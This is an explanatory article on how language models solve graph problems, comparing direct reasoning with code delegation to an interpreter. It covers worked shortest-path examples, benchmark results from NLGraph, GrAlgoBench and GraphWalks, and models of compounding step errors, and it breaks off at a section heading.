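# Graph problems solved by language models: writing code for an interpreter compared with reasoning directly

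## What does it mean to hand a graph problem to code?

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. It can represent a road map, a computer network, a family tree or the order of tasks on a building site. People in many trades therefore face graph questions, such as whether one place is reachable from another, which route is shortest, or which link is the bottleneck.

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, can answer graph problems given as plain text in two ways. In direct reasoning, the model reads the graph and works out the answer itself. In code delegation, the model writes a program, and an interpreter (software that executes programs) runs it to produce the answer. Researchers have compared the accuracy and cost of the two methods since about 2024.

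### Graphs and the problems people pose on them

OpenDSA's *Graphs Chapter Introduction*, part of a Virginia Tech textbook, gives the standard vocabulary. An edge may have a direction, like a one-way street, and may have a weight, such as a distance or a price. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge leads from each node to the next.

To put a graph into a prompt, someone has to write it out, and there are two common forms. An edge list names every edge once. The one below, put here in numerical order, comes from a sample question that Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning*, put into one of their prompts:

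(0,3,1) (0,4,2) (0,6,3) (0,7,7) (0,8,1) (3,4,4) (3,6,10) (3,7,7) (3,8,1) (4,5,3) (5,6,3) (6,8,1)

Each triple gives two nodes and the weight of the undirected edge between them, so (0,4,2) joins nodes 0 and 4 with an edge of weight 2. The nodes are numbered from 0 to 9, but nodes 1, 2 and 9 have no edges.

An adjacency list holds the same information grouped by node. Its entry for node 8 would list nodes 0, 3 and 6, each with weight 1. This form is longer because every undirected edge appears under both of its ends (24 entries here, against 12 triples), but it keeps a node's neighbours in one place. In the edge list, a reader has to search for them, and node 8 comes second in all three of its triples.

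Five problems recur in the research on language models and graphs. The small graph above is enough to show what each of them asks.

| Problem | What it asks | Answer on the 12-edge graph |
|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Does any path join two given nodes? | Nodes 8 and 5: yes. Nodes 8 and 9: no. |
| Shortest path | Which path between two nodes has the lowest total weight? | From 8 to 5: through node 6, at a cost of 4. |
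| Minimum spanning tree | Which edges keep all the nodes connected at the lowest total weight? | Six edges costing 15, for the seven nodes that have edges. |
| Maximum clique | What is the largest set of nodes in which every pair shares an edge? | Nodes 0, 3, 6 and 8. |
| Travelling salesman | What is the cheapest round trip that visits every node once? | 0–7–3–8–6–5–4–0 at a cost of 24, for the same seven nodes. |

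Connectivity, shortest path and minimum spanning tree have polynomial-time algorithms, whose number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Black's (2004) dictionary entry *polynomial time* calls such algorithms, broadly speaking, reasonable to compute. Maximum clique and travelling salesman are NP-hard, which means that a computer can translate every problem in NP into either of them in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check in polynomial time.

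IEEE's *NP-hard problem* points out that NP-hardness also covers problems that ask for a best solution, where even checking the answer may be difficult. The standard example, which NIST's *NP-hard* (2021) also uses, is the traveling salesman problem. Adding up the tour in the table confirms that its total is 24, but doesn't prove that no other tour has a smaller total. The proof is short for this graph because node 7 connects only to nodes 0 and 3, and node 5 connects only to nodes 4 and 6. That leaves two possible tours, and the other one totals 26.

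Older accounts often explain "NP-hard" as "needs exponential time", which relied on the exponential-time hypothesis, a conjecture that OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The usual argument that maximum clique takes exponential time also relied on it, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The P versus NP question, which asks whether any NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, was still open in late November 2026, according to The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026).

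### Two ways to answer

Hu and colleagues write the two approaches in a compact notation. Let G be the graph, Q the question, M the model and A the answer. Direct reasoning is then

M(G, Q) → A

and code delegation is

M(G, Q) → C, followed by exec(C) → A

where C is a program and exec means running it. Under direct reasoning the answer is part of the model's own text, whether or not the model writes out intermediate steps first. Under code delegation the last arrow has no M in it. That also settles a borderline case. Sometimes a model writes a program and then predicts, in words, what the program would print. Nothing has run, so the answer still comes from M. This is in-model simulation, and it belongs with direct reasoning however much code appears on the page.

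When a language model hands a graph problem to code, it still has to interpret the question, choose an algorithm, write that algorithm correctly and get the graph into the program. The interpreter takes over the repeated steps of looking up, adding, comparing and overwriting numbers.

The amount of repetition is clearest on an NP-hard problem. With 20 cities, all of them linked, a travelling salesman has about 6 × 10¹⁶ different round trips to choose from. A well-known method avoids listing them all by recording the shortest route for every set of cities already visited and every possible last stop. Hu and colleagues print pseudocode for this method that fits on a page or so. Running it on 20 cities means setting up a table of about 21 million cells and filling in some five million of them. A model can write the page of code and leave those five million entries to the interpreter, whereas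 working through them in prose would be impractical.

The interpreter doesn't help with the parts of the problem that the model still has to do. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that an interpreter will execute a wrong program as accurately as a right one.

### One shortest path, worked both ways

The sample problem for the 12-edge graph is to find the weight of the shortest path from node 8 to node 5. The textbook method is Dijkstra's algorithm, which keeps a table of the lowest total weight found so far from the start to each node. At every step it closes the open node with the lowest total and checks whether going through that node gives a lower-weight route to any open neighbour. Closing a node is safe as long as no edge has a negative weight, because any other route to it would have to pass through an open node whose total is already at least as high.

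Here is the full trace, taking the lowest-numbered node when there is a tie:

| Step | Node closed (cost from node 8) | Routes checked | Changes to the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 (0) | 3 | Nodes 0, 3 and 6 each get cost 1 |
| 2 | 0 (1) | 4 | Node 4 gets cost 3, node 7 gets cost 8 |
| 3 | 3 (1) | 3 | None |
| 4 | 6 (1) | 1 | Node 5 gets cost 4 |
| 5 | 4 (3) | 1 | None: reaching node 5 this way would cost 6 |
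| 6 | 5 (4) | 0 | Target closed, so the answer is 4 |

That makes twelve additions, one for each edge in the graph, each followed by a comparison. Six of these steps change the table, and six nodes change from open to closed, for a total of twelve state updates. (The total depends on how ties are broken. Closing node 3 before node 0 adds one more update, because node 4 first gets a distance of 5 and then 3.) A model that reasons directly by this method has to find the right weight and current distance each time, in text that may be many lines back.

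It doesn't have to use this method, though. Only nodes 4 and 6 connect to node 5, and both of those edges weigh 3. A route from node 8 must use at least one edge before that, and no edge in the graph weighs less than 1. The shortest route therefore weighs at least 4, and the route through node 6 has a total weight of exactly 4. This short argument is also direct reasoning. It works because the graph is small and sparse and its weights happen to allow a route that meets the lower bound. On a dense graph with a few hundred nodes, a reader could not count on finding a similar argument.

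To delegate the same question, a model could write this:

```python
import networkx as nx

edges = [(0,3,1), (0,4,2), (0,6,3), (0,7,7), (0,8,1), (3,4,4),
         (3,6,10), (3,7,7), (3,8,1), (4,5,3), (5,6,3), (6,8,1)]

G = nx.Graph()
G.add_nodes_from(range(10))
G.add_weighted_edges_from(edges)
print(nx.dijkstra_path_length(G, 8, 5))
```

The program prints 4. Its first line loads NetworkX, a free Python package for building and analysing networks. The developers first described the package in a 2008 conference paper, and NetworkX's *Software for Complex Networks* (2025) documents release 3.6.1, from December 2025. NetworkX includes most of the textbook algorithms, which is why research on models that write graph code uses it so often. The function that adds the edges accepts triples of two nodes and a weight, as NetworkX's *Graph.add_weighted_edges_from* specifies, so the program can use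 the edge list from the prompt almost unchanged.

None of the twelve additions appears in the program. The line that finds the path would be the same for a graph with a thousand times as many edges. The edge list would be longer, though, and in this version the model has to copy all of it correctly, which here means 36 numbers.

Small choices in the other lines encode the model's interpretation of the question. If the model had loaded the edges without weights, the program would have printed 2, the number of edges on the route, without an error or warning, because *dijkstra_path_length* assumes a default weight of one, according to the NetworkX documentation. If the model had built a directed graph, the program would have stopped with a "no path" error, because node 8 comes second in all of its triples and no edge would have led out of it.

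Even the line that adds the ten nodes matters for some questions. If a user asks whether the whole graph is connected, the correct answer is no, because nodes 1, 2 and 9 have no edges. Without that line, the NetworkX graph would not include those three nodes, and the answer would be yes.

### Where the idea came from

The practice of having a model write code and an interpreter run it is older than its use on graph problems. The figures in this part come from models that are now years out of date.

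In November 2022, two groups proposed handing problems to code, both mainly for arithmetic. In *PAL* (Program-aided Language Models), Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) used Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI. They showed it a few worked examples whose steps were lines of Python, with the final answers left out, and then ran the program it wrote for each new question. This solved 72.0% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, compared with 65.6% when the same model used chain-of-thought prompting, which asks for written steps in ordinary language.

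Gao and colleagues got a more telling result when they replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought accuracy fell to 23.1%, while the programs still solved 61.2% of the questions. They then compared the written reasoning for the easy and hard versions of 25 questions. In 16 cases it was nearly identical, so the model still had the right plan but got the arithmetic wrong.

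In *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) made the same separation, arguing that language models are inefficient at iteration. They calculated that a model that gets each addition right 90% of the time has a less than 1% chance of getting 50 right in a row. Similarly, twelve steps at 99% accuracy each all come out right about 89% of the time. These calculations assume that errors are independent and that any error makes the final answer wrong. The second assumption is too strict for the trace above, where a wrong cost for node 7 could easily leave the answer unchanged. But the argument still applies to graph problems, because graph algorithms consist almost entirely of repeated steps, and the number of steps grows with the graph.

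Chen and colleagues ran a control experiment that complicates the idea that code helps only by fixing bad arithmetic. They attached a calculator to the chain-of-thought answers to correct the sums. This raised Codex's score on GSM8K only from 63.1% to 65.4%, compared with 71.6% when it wrote programs. They attributed the small gain to the rigid way the calculator's corrections were inserted into the text. The experiment therefore shows that correcting sums afterwards worked less well than running a program, but not that programs also help with planning.

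Graph problems entered this research in 2023, at first without models writing code. In *Can Language Models Solve Graph Problems in Natural Language?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2023) introduced NLGraph, one of the first benchmarks in the area. It contains 29,370 problems on eight tasks, from connectivity to maximum flow, using randomly generated graphs that mostly have between 5 and 35 nodes. They tested OpenAI models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 generations with a range of prompting methods, all of which were forms of direct reasoning. Where a question had several valid answers, such as ordering tasks by their prerequisites, an external program graded the response.

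The first methods that had models write programs for graph problems appeared in 2024. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) openly modelled one of them, *CodeGraph*, on the two arithmetic papers of 2022.

Those early methods typically ran a program once and took its output as the answer. Gao and colleagues had noted that a model could run its program piece by piece and use each result to write the next piece, but they used a single run for simplicity. Working in this loop is now common practice. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) traces the development from the 2022 papers to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, in which the surrounding software runs the model's code and returns the results, including error messages, for the model to act on.

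## How accurate are models that reason over a graph without running code?

In 2023, accuracy depended heavily on the task. Wang and colleagues ran most of their NLGraph tests on text-davinci-003, a model from the GPT-3 generation. With chain-of-thought prompting and a few worked examples, the model answered 94% of connectivity questions correctly on graphs of 5 to 10 nodes and 77% on graphs of 26 to 35 nodes, where guessing would score 50%. Shortest paths were much harder, with accuracy of 64% on 5 to 10 nodes and 29.5% on 11 to 20. The model correctly judged whether a graph of 26 to 35 nodes contained a loop 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Chain-of-thought prompting generally lowered scores on maximum flow and on ordering tasks by their prerequisites.

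Wang and colleagues concluded that even the good connectivity scores came partly from surface cues, such as how often the prompt mentions a node. When they built sets of graphs shaped as chains and cliques to test this, performance dropped by more than 40%. In a long chain, two nodes can be connected even though the prompt mentions each only once or twice.

The other early benchmark, GraphQA, comes from the 2023 paper *Talk like a Graph* by Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi, which is mainly about how to turn a graph into text. The benchmark's graphs had 5 to 20 nodes. Accuracy varied with the task and with the wording used for the nodes and edges.

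Since then, developers have begun to train reasoning models, which write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Benchmarks were slower to change. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models Through Graph Algorithm Problems* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) lists nine earlier benchmarks, none with graphs of more than 50 nodes.

### Larger graphs from real networks

Zhang and colleagues built their own benchmark, GrAlgoBench, which has 2,700 graphs, 50 for each combination of nine tasks and six size levels. They took the graphs from larger real networks, including co-authorship records, airline routes, Wikipedia links and the streets of London, Sydney, Dublin and Rome. They kept the real names, so a node might be labelled "Quarter Sessions Road" rather than 17. The graphs average about 19 edges at the smallest level (8 to 15 nodes) and about 408 at the largest (121 to 160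 nodes).

The nine tasks fall into three classes by the kind of algorithm models tend to use on them. To identify the algorithms, the team had a language model label the methods in reasoning models' answers, then kept tasks where the choice of method was fairly clear.

| Class | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enumeration: list the candidates and compare them | Highest number of edges at any node | Triangle with the greatest total node weight | Largest clique |
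| Exploration: follow edges outward, backing up where necessary | Number of root-to-leaf paths in a tree above a given weight | Number of nodes within k steps of a given node | Diameter (the longest of all the shortest paths) |
| Intuition: take the best-looking option at each step | Largest subgraph in which every node has at least k neighbours | Minimum spanning tree | Node that can reach the fewest others within a distance limit |

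The last class, "intuition", covers what textbooks call greedy algorithms. The name is odd because these include Dijkstra's algorithm, which the previous section traced and which is not intuitive to carry out.

The team collected eight answers per problem from most models and four from a few more expensive ones, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. They report pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of the k answers was right, and cons@k, the share on which the most common answer was right. Cons@k better reflects what a user can rely on, because a user without the answer key can't tell which attempts are correct.

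The table gives cons@k, averaged over the three classes, for models from Alibaba's Qwen series with 32 billion parameters.

| Model | 8–15 nodes | 16–30 nodes | 31–50 nodes | 81–120 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B (reasoning model) | 99% | 92% | 69% | 32% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 98% | 85% | 63% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 76% | 43% | 23% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (older, no reasoning mode) | 34% | 15% | 13% | 7% |

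Qwen3-32B appears twice because users can switch its reasoning mode on and off. On graphs of 16 to 30 nodes, turning it on doubled the score. So the 2023 results don't show what reasoning models can do on small graphs, which they had mostly mastered by 2025. But in every row, scores fall steeply as the graphs get larger.

Bigger models lost accuracy more slowly as graphs grew. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, with about seven times as many parameters, scored 97% on graphs of 31 to 50 nodes and 58% on graphs of 81 to 120. On the larger graphs, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 55%, and all the other models scored below 50%, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (45%) and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini (40%). Above 120 nodes, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped to 36%, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model with downloadable weights, dropped from 28% to 14%.

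Zhang and colleagues report that most models fall below 50% on graphs with more than 120 nodes. That fits the lenient pass@k scores. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored 87% by that measure on graphs with 31 to 50 nodes, 59% on those with 81 to 120 and 47% above 120. By majority vote, most models already scored below 50% at 81 to 120 nodes.

Accuracy also varies greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. In the no-code half of an experiment on running code, Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini solved no minimum-spanning-tree problems in any attempt on graphs of 121 to 160 nodes. On graphs of the same size, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini each found the heaviest triangle in at least one attempt on 87% of problems, and Qwen3-32B did so on 60%.

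Almost every model did best on enumeration and worst on intuition. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning models are fairly good at systematic listing and poor at quick judgement. Another explanation for part of the gap is that some answers are easier to guess. The size of the largest clique in a sparse graph is a small whole number, so a model has a decent chance of guessing it in eight attempts, while the total weight of a spanning tree could be any of a hundred or more values. On graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, Qwen2.5-32B gave the right clique size at least once on 80% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on only 26%. It scored zero on spanning trees by both measures.

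Guessing may also explain a result that puzzled Zhang and colleagues. On graphs of 51 to 80 nodes, QwQ-32B scored higher at finding the diameter (87%) than at counting the nodes within k steps of a given node (63%), although finding the diameter takes far more work. They attribute this to training data weighted towards classic problems. But those are pass@k scores, and the order reverses under majority vote, with 37% for the diameter and 43% for the count. Guessing doesn't explain the whole gap between the classes of problem, because some of it remains under majority vote, the stricter measure. On graphs of 31 to 50 nodes, GPT-OSS-20B's majority-vote scores were 59% for enumeration, 50% for exploration and 39% for intuition.

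### Is it the length or the difficulty?

A larger graph makes the prompt longer and also takes more steps to solve. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues made 50 graphs with 80 nodes and 200 edges each, used them for three of the tasks, and changed only the node names. Longer names increased the prompt length from about 4,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to 8,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000.

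On the triangle task, DeepSeek-R1 scored 100% on 4,000-token prompts and 22% on 64,000-token prompts. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 68% to 10% over the same range. These are pass@k scores, so on 78% of the longest prompts, all k of DeepSeek-R1's answers were wrong. The triangles and the necessary comparisons were the same at every length, so difficulty in the usual sense cannot explain the drop.

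It is less clear that the models failed because they couldn't read the graph. A prompt for one of these graphs has to list every node once and then name both ends of every edge, which makes 480 names. At 64,000 tokens, each name is about 130 tokens long. Zhang and colleagues limited every answer to 32,768 tokens. If that limit applied here too, a model that wrote names out in full would have run out of room after about 250 of them. Long names make both reading the graph and writing intermediate steps take more tokens. The experiment does not separate these effects, but it does show that a graph can become unsolvable for a model without gaining any nodes or edges.

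The token limit also affects the main results, because a model still working at 32,768 tokens had given no final answer and scored zero. Some failures on the largest graphs may be unfinished work rather than mistakes. In their analysis of wrong answers, discussed in a later section, Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors mainly to slips in carrying out a suitable algorithm.

### Does the format of the graph matter?

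Performance on GraphQA depended on the input format. Zhang and colleagues, however, compared an edge list, an adjacency list, a table, and a version with numbers in place of street names, and concluded that performance is "largely independent of input format".

Their evidence for this is thin. It covers one model, Qwen3-32B, on two tasks and on graphs of up to 50 nodes. On 8 to 15 nodes every format scored 100%, which leaves no room for a difference. On 16 to 30 nodes the majority-vote scores all lay between 83% and 97%. On 31 to 50 nodes the formats come apart:

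| Format | Nodes within k steps (pass@k / cons@k) | Minimum spanning tree (pass@k / cons@k) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge list | 93% / 67% | 23% / 13% |
| Adjacency list | 100% / 100% | 23% / 3% |
| Table | 87% / 77% | 53% / 13% |
| Numbers as node names | 97% / 83% | 53% / 27% |

All the published percentages are multiples of one-thirtieth, which suggests 30 problems per cell. If so, the adjacency list raised the number of correct majority answers on the step-counting task from 20 to 30 out of 30, which is too large a gain to attribute to chance. The gain also makes sense because counting the nodes within k steps means looking up one node's neighbours after another. The usual method for finding a spanning tree is to sort all the edges by weight, so grouping them by node doesn't help. The spanning-tree differences are smaller in absolute terms and could partly be noise, though the good results for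 numbered nodes agree with the experiment on name length.

The two findings are compatible if format matters mainly when a model is near its limit. Models from 2023 were near their limit at 10 or 20 nodes. Qwen3-32B handled graphs of that size well in every format, and format began to matter at around 40 nodes.

### Where frontier models stand in 2026

All the models in GrAlgoBench date from 2025 or earlier. The best evidence for newer models comes from GraphWalks, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025 alongside GPT-4.1. The prompt contains a long list of directed edges between nodes with meaningless hexadecimal names. In one version, the model must carry out a breadth-first search (BFS) from a random node, following edges outward one layer at a time, and list the nodes at a given depth. In the other, it must list a node's parents, which are all the nodes with an edge leading into it.

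The usual GraphWalks score is F1, which combines the share of listed nodes that are correct with the share of correct nodes that the model listed. If the right answer has ten nodes and the model lists nine of them plus a wrong one, F1 is 90%, whereas exact match would be zero. A partly correct answer therefore scores higher on GraphWalks than it would on GrAlgoBench.

OpenAI's models improved quickly on BFS prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. AI Stats, a site that collects developers' own figures, lists 77.3% for o3 in April 2025 and 78.3% for GPT-5 that August, both at high reasoning effort. GPT-5.2 reached 94% in December 2025, and GPT-5.4 scored 93% in March 2026. LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS &lt;128k* lists the same score for GPT-5.2 and an average of 66% across eleven models.

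Longer prompts still separate the strongest models. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published these F1 scores in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5:

| Task and prompt length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFS, 256,000 tokens | 91.1% | 85.7% | 85.9% | 73.7% |
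| BFS, 1 million tokens | 79.4% | 74.3% | 68.1% | 45.4% |
| Parents, 256,000 tokens | 99.96% | 99.9% | 99.3% | 90.1% |
| Parents, 1 million tokens | 97.5% | 95.5% | 83.3% | 58.5% |

These graphs are far larger than any in GrAlgoBench. Even if each edge takes 50 tokens, which is a high estimate, a prompt of 256,000 tokens holds about 5,000 edges, or twelve times the average for GrAlgoBench's largest level. Mythos 5 took the shorter parents test five times. In four of the runs it missed one node on one problem, and it made no other errors.

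The scores in the table are only roughly comparable between companies. The Claude scores are averages over five runs, while those for GPT-5.5 come from OpenAI's own announcement and used the "xhigh" effort setting. Anthropic also changed the scoring to give full marks for an empty answer when the correct answer is empty, where the published scoring gives zero, and reworded the BFS prompt to specify that the model should list nodes at exactly the stated depth rather than up to it. Some of Claude's lead may come from these changes. Outsiders cannot repeat the runs at one million tokens because the problems exceed the limit of Anthropic's public service.

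Anthropic's account of the test does not mention tools or Claude's effort level. An anonymous summary of the card on jc-aiwiki lists the effort level as maximum. If Claude could run code, its scores would not strictly measure direct reasoning, but the code would have been of limited help. The graph was in the prompt, so a program could use it only after Claude had found the relevant edges and copied them out, which is most of the work in this test.

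The GraphWalks scores show that the best language models can now handle some long descriptions of graphs. In the name-length experiment, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell to 22% at 64,000 tokens. On GraphWalks, Mythos 5 followed edges through prompts four times as long and got most of the nodes right.

Accuracy still declines as the input gets longer, but only at much greater lengths. When the input grew from 256,000 tokens to one million, the shortfall from a perfect BFS score a little more than doubled for all three models: from 8.9 points to 20.6 for Mythos 5, from 14.1 to 31.9 for Opus 4.8, and from 26.3 to 54.6 for GPT-5.5.

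More recent models may well have extended this again, but Anthropic has stopped reporting GraphWalks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, each include only one test under long context, ProgramBench, in which the model rebuilds a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Neither document explains why GraphWalks is missing. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Simon Willison reports 96.3% on prompts of 512,000 to one million tokens in the company's eight-needle test, where the model has to return one of eight similar passages from a long text. That is a strong result for retrieval, but finding a passage is closer to the parents task than to a search that has to build each layer on the one before.

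GraphWalks also doesn't show whether models have since improved on the tasks where GrAlgoBench's models did worst. A breadth-first search to a fixed depth involves only the part of the graph around the starting node, whereas a minimum spanning tree depends on every edge, and one mistake can change the total. GrAlgoBench scores had a correlation of 0.77 with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Mythos 5 answers 94.1% of the hardest GPQA questions correctly, so it would probably score above zero on large spanning trees, where Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini both scored zero. Its score is hard to estimate more precisely from a correlation among weaker models.

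## Why do direct answers go wrong, and can training fix it?

A model that gets a spanning tree wrong may have chosen an unsuitable method, misremembered the graph, or made a mistake while carrying out a suitable method. To find out how common each error is, Zhang and colleagues sorted the mistakes in GrAlgoBench answers with wrong final results into four classes. The examples below illustrate these classes using the shortest path from node 8 to node 5 in the 12-edge graph, where the right answer is 4.

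| Class of error | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | A method that can't solve the problem, or does so inefficiently | Always taking the cheapest edge to a new node, which gives 9 |
| Execution | A wrong update, a skipped step or a misjudged condition | Closing node 6 without recording node 5's new cost, which gives 6 |
| Information | Adding, losing or changing nodes and edges | Remembering the edge between 6 and 8 as one between 6 and 7, which gives 6 |
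| Output quality | Needless repetition | Going through node 3's edges twice, which still gives 4 |

To label the errors, Qwen2.5-72B grouped the paragraphs of each answer into sections, and OpenAI's o3-mini tagged each section with one or more errors. Three postgraduate students with experience of competitive programming reviewed a subset and found the labels consistent with their own judgement.

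For Qwen3-32B with reasoning on, execution errors made up 35.3% of the labels on exploration tasks and 48.6% on intuition tasks, while selection errors made up 5.5% and 5.7%. The most common execution errors were wrong updates to intermediate results and omitted steps, so the model usually had a workable plan but made mistakes carrying it out.

On exploration tasks, a further 37.7% of the labels were for redundancy and just over 21% for misremembered nodes or edges. These figures add up to about 100%, so they are shares of labels, not of answers. Redundant text doesn't by itself make an answer wrong. Of the other labels, about 57% were for execution, about a third for misremembering and about 9% for selection. Misremembering was more common without reasoning, reaching 42.6% of labels in some cases.

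Counting labels probably exaggerates the gap between errors in carrying out a method and errors in choosing one. A model chooses its method once or twice per problem but may carry out hundreds of steps, and one bad choice is enough to spoil the answer. Six times as many slips as bad methods therefore doesn't mean that slips spoil six times as many answers. Better evidence comes from experiments, described below, in which researchers gave models the plan and the models still failed.

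Reasoning models spend much of their text trying to catch their own mistakes. To measure how well this works, Zhang and colleagues split answers at words such as "wait", "but" and "so", then used Qwen2.5-72B to pick out the segments that checked earlier work. In most cases, fewer than 30% of these checks correctly found an error. Most of the others repeated earlier steps or added irrelevant material.

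That figure counts a check as ineffective even when the work was correct and there was no error to find, so it doesn't measure what share of the real errors the checks missed. It does show that most of the checking changed nothing, and the wrong answers show that many errors remained afterward.

### How small errors add up

If a model makes an error on each step with probability ε, and the errors are independent, the chance of a flawless run of m steps is (1 − ε)^m. This falls quickly:

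| Error rate per step | 20 steps | 100 steps | 400 steps | Run length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 2% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 67% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.8% | 99% | 96% | about 6,900 steps |

Finding a spanning tree usually means deciding for each edge in turn whether to keep it. A model that makes one mistake per hundred edges would solve most of GrAlgoBench's smallest spanning-tree problems, which have about 19 edges, and almost none of the largest, which have about 408. Qwen3-32B's scores on this task fell from 100% to zero.

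The last column uses a formula from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, where success falls to a level s after a run of ln(s) / ln(1 − ε) steps. They are optimistic about small gains, because raising accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% makes the model's reliable runs ten times as long, even though the improvement looks tiny on a short test.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions only for illustration, and in their own experiments the error rate does not stay constant.

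### A model of errors that grow with depth

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose that each step becomes less reliable the further a model gets into a chain of reasoning. In their model, the error rate at step d is

ε(d) = ε₀ + γ·d / L_eff

Here ε₀ is the baseline error rate, γ controls how fast the rate grows, and L_eff is the number of steps over which a model can keep usable track of what it has written. The chance of a flawless run is the product of all the terms 1 − ε(d). Since 1 − x is never greater than e^(−x), the chance for m steps is at most

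exp(−m·ε₀ − γ·m(m + 1) / (2·L_eff))

The first term is ordinary compounding. The second grows roughly with the square of m, because a longer run has more steps and the extra steps are the least reliable.

For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, Guo and colleagues set ε₀ = 0.02, γ = 0.15 and L_eff = 150. The error rate starts at about 2% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every step. At 30 steps, rounding m(m + 1) to m², the first term is 0.60 and the second is 0.45, so the predicted chance of success is e^(−1.05), or about 35%. A constant 2% error rate would give 55%. The predicted chance falls to 50% at 22.3 steps, which Guo and colleagues call the deterministic horizon. For a 95% chance of success, the limit is 2.4 steps.

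The main test is a puzzle in which the model gets a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and has to put it into a given order by swapping neighbouring items, writing out the new list after each swap. The depth of a puzzle is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. A program applies the model's swaps to the original list and checks that they produce the target.

The puzzle is a pathfinding problem on a graph with a node for every ordering and an edge for every swap. The graph is too large to fit in a prompt, since 16 items have about 20 trillion orderings. The puzzle therefore tests whether a model can track a changing state, the skill that fails in GrAlgoBench's update errors, but it doesn't test recall of a long edge list.

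The next table compares GPT-4o's measured accuracy with the two formulas, worked out for the middle of each depth range.

| Depth | Constant 2% error | Rising error | GPT-4o unaided | GPT-4o with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 89% | 88% | 87.5% | 94.2% |
| 11–20 | 73% | 65% | 64.5% | 93.8% |
| 21–30 | 60% | 43% | 43.0% | 92.1% |
| 31–40 | 49% | 26% | 25.8% | 89.4% |
| 41–50 | 40% | 14% | 13.9% | 86.7% |
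| Over 50 | – | – | 6.6% | 82.3% |

Guo and colleagues ran the same comparison on twelve models. On puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, the models solved 17–42% unaided and 76–94% with the solver. Claude Opus 4.5, the newest of them, went from 34.8% to 93.6%. Prompting helped much less. Telling a model how many swaps the best solution takes added 3.6 to 6.9 points, and encouraging longer reasoning added about one point.

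Other state-tracking tasks gave similar results. In one, the model had to track the variables through a Python program of 5 to 40 statements with no loops. GPT-4o was right 27.8% of the time without a tool and 89.2% of the time with one.

The gap between the last two columns of the table is larger than a model would gain by writing its own code, because the solver was a ready-made search program and the model only had to give it the starting order and the target. Guo and colleagues therefore call the gap an upper limit on the benefit of delegation. Even with a perfect solver, the models failed on 6–24% of the deeper puzzles because they made errors in formatting, copying and reading the result.

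### How far to trust the horizon

Guo and colleagues fitted the rising-error formula to GPT-4o's scores, so the close match between the two is not a successful prediction. The data determine only the ratio of γ to L_eff, and the separate values, 0.15 and 150, are assumptions. The formula also limits the chance of a flawless run, whereas the scores count correct final results, which a run can reach despite an error. The data do support a rising error rate, since a constant rate fits much worse, but an error model with a further quadratic term fitted better than the one Guo and colleagues kept.

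The explanation for the rise is weaker. Guo and colleagues attribute it to attention, the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier text. They measured attention in open-weight models and found that it spreads more thinly as a chain gets longer. They estimate that this spreading accounts for only about 11% of the growth in errors that the formula requires. They attribute the other 89% to a loss of attention on the key parts of the text, which they did not measure separately.

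The reported horizons of the twelve models range from 19 to 31 steps, but some are hard to reconcile with the accuracy scores. Llama-3.3-70B solved 24.6% of the puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, ten percentage points fewer than Claude Opus 4.5, yet its reported horizon is 28 steps and Claude's is 27. The scores and horizons can both be right only if Llama's accuracy collapses almost immediately after depth 28. Guo and colleagues use four open-weight models, including Llama, to derive a rule that the horizon grows with the square root of a model's internal width, so an error in Llama's horizon would affect the rule. They concede that a rule based on the number of parameters fits the four models at least as well.

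Guo and colleagues disclose that Wu is affiliated with two companies, Brain Investing and Stellaris AI, which may have commercial interests in AI systems that use tools. They say neither company funded the study or had a role in it, and they declare no competing interests for Guo or Yiu. In the acknowledgements of a doctoral thesis, also called *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) describes helping to start both companies and calls Yiu "my director at both companies". These ties are a reason to want a replication by other researchers, though they don't make the results wrong.

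### Longer runs without an interpreter

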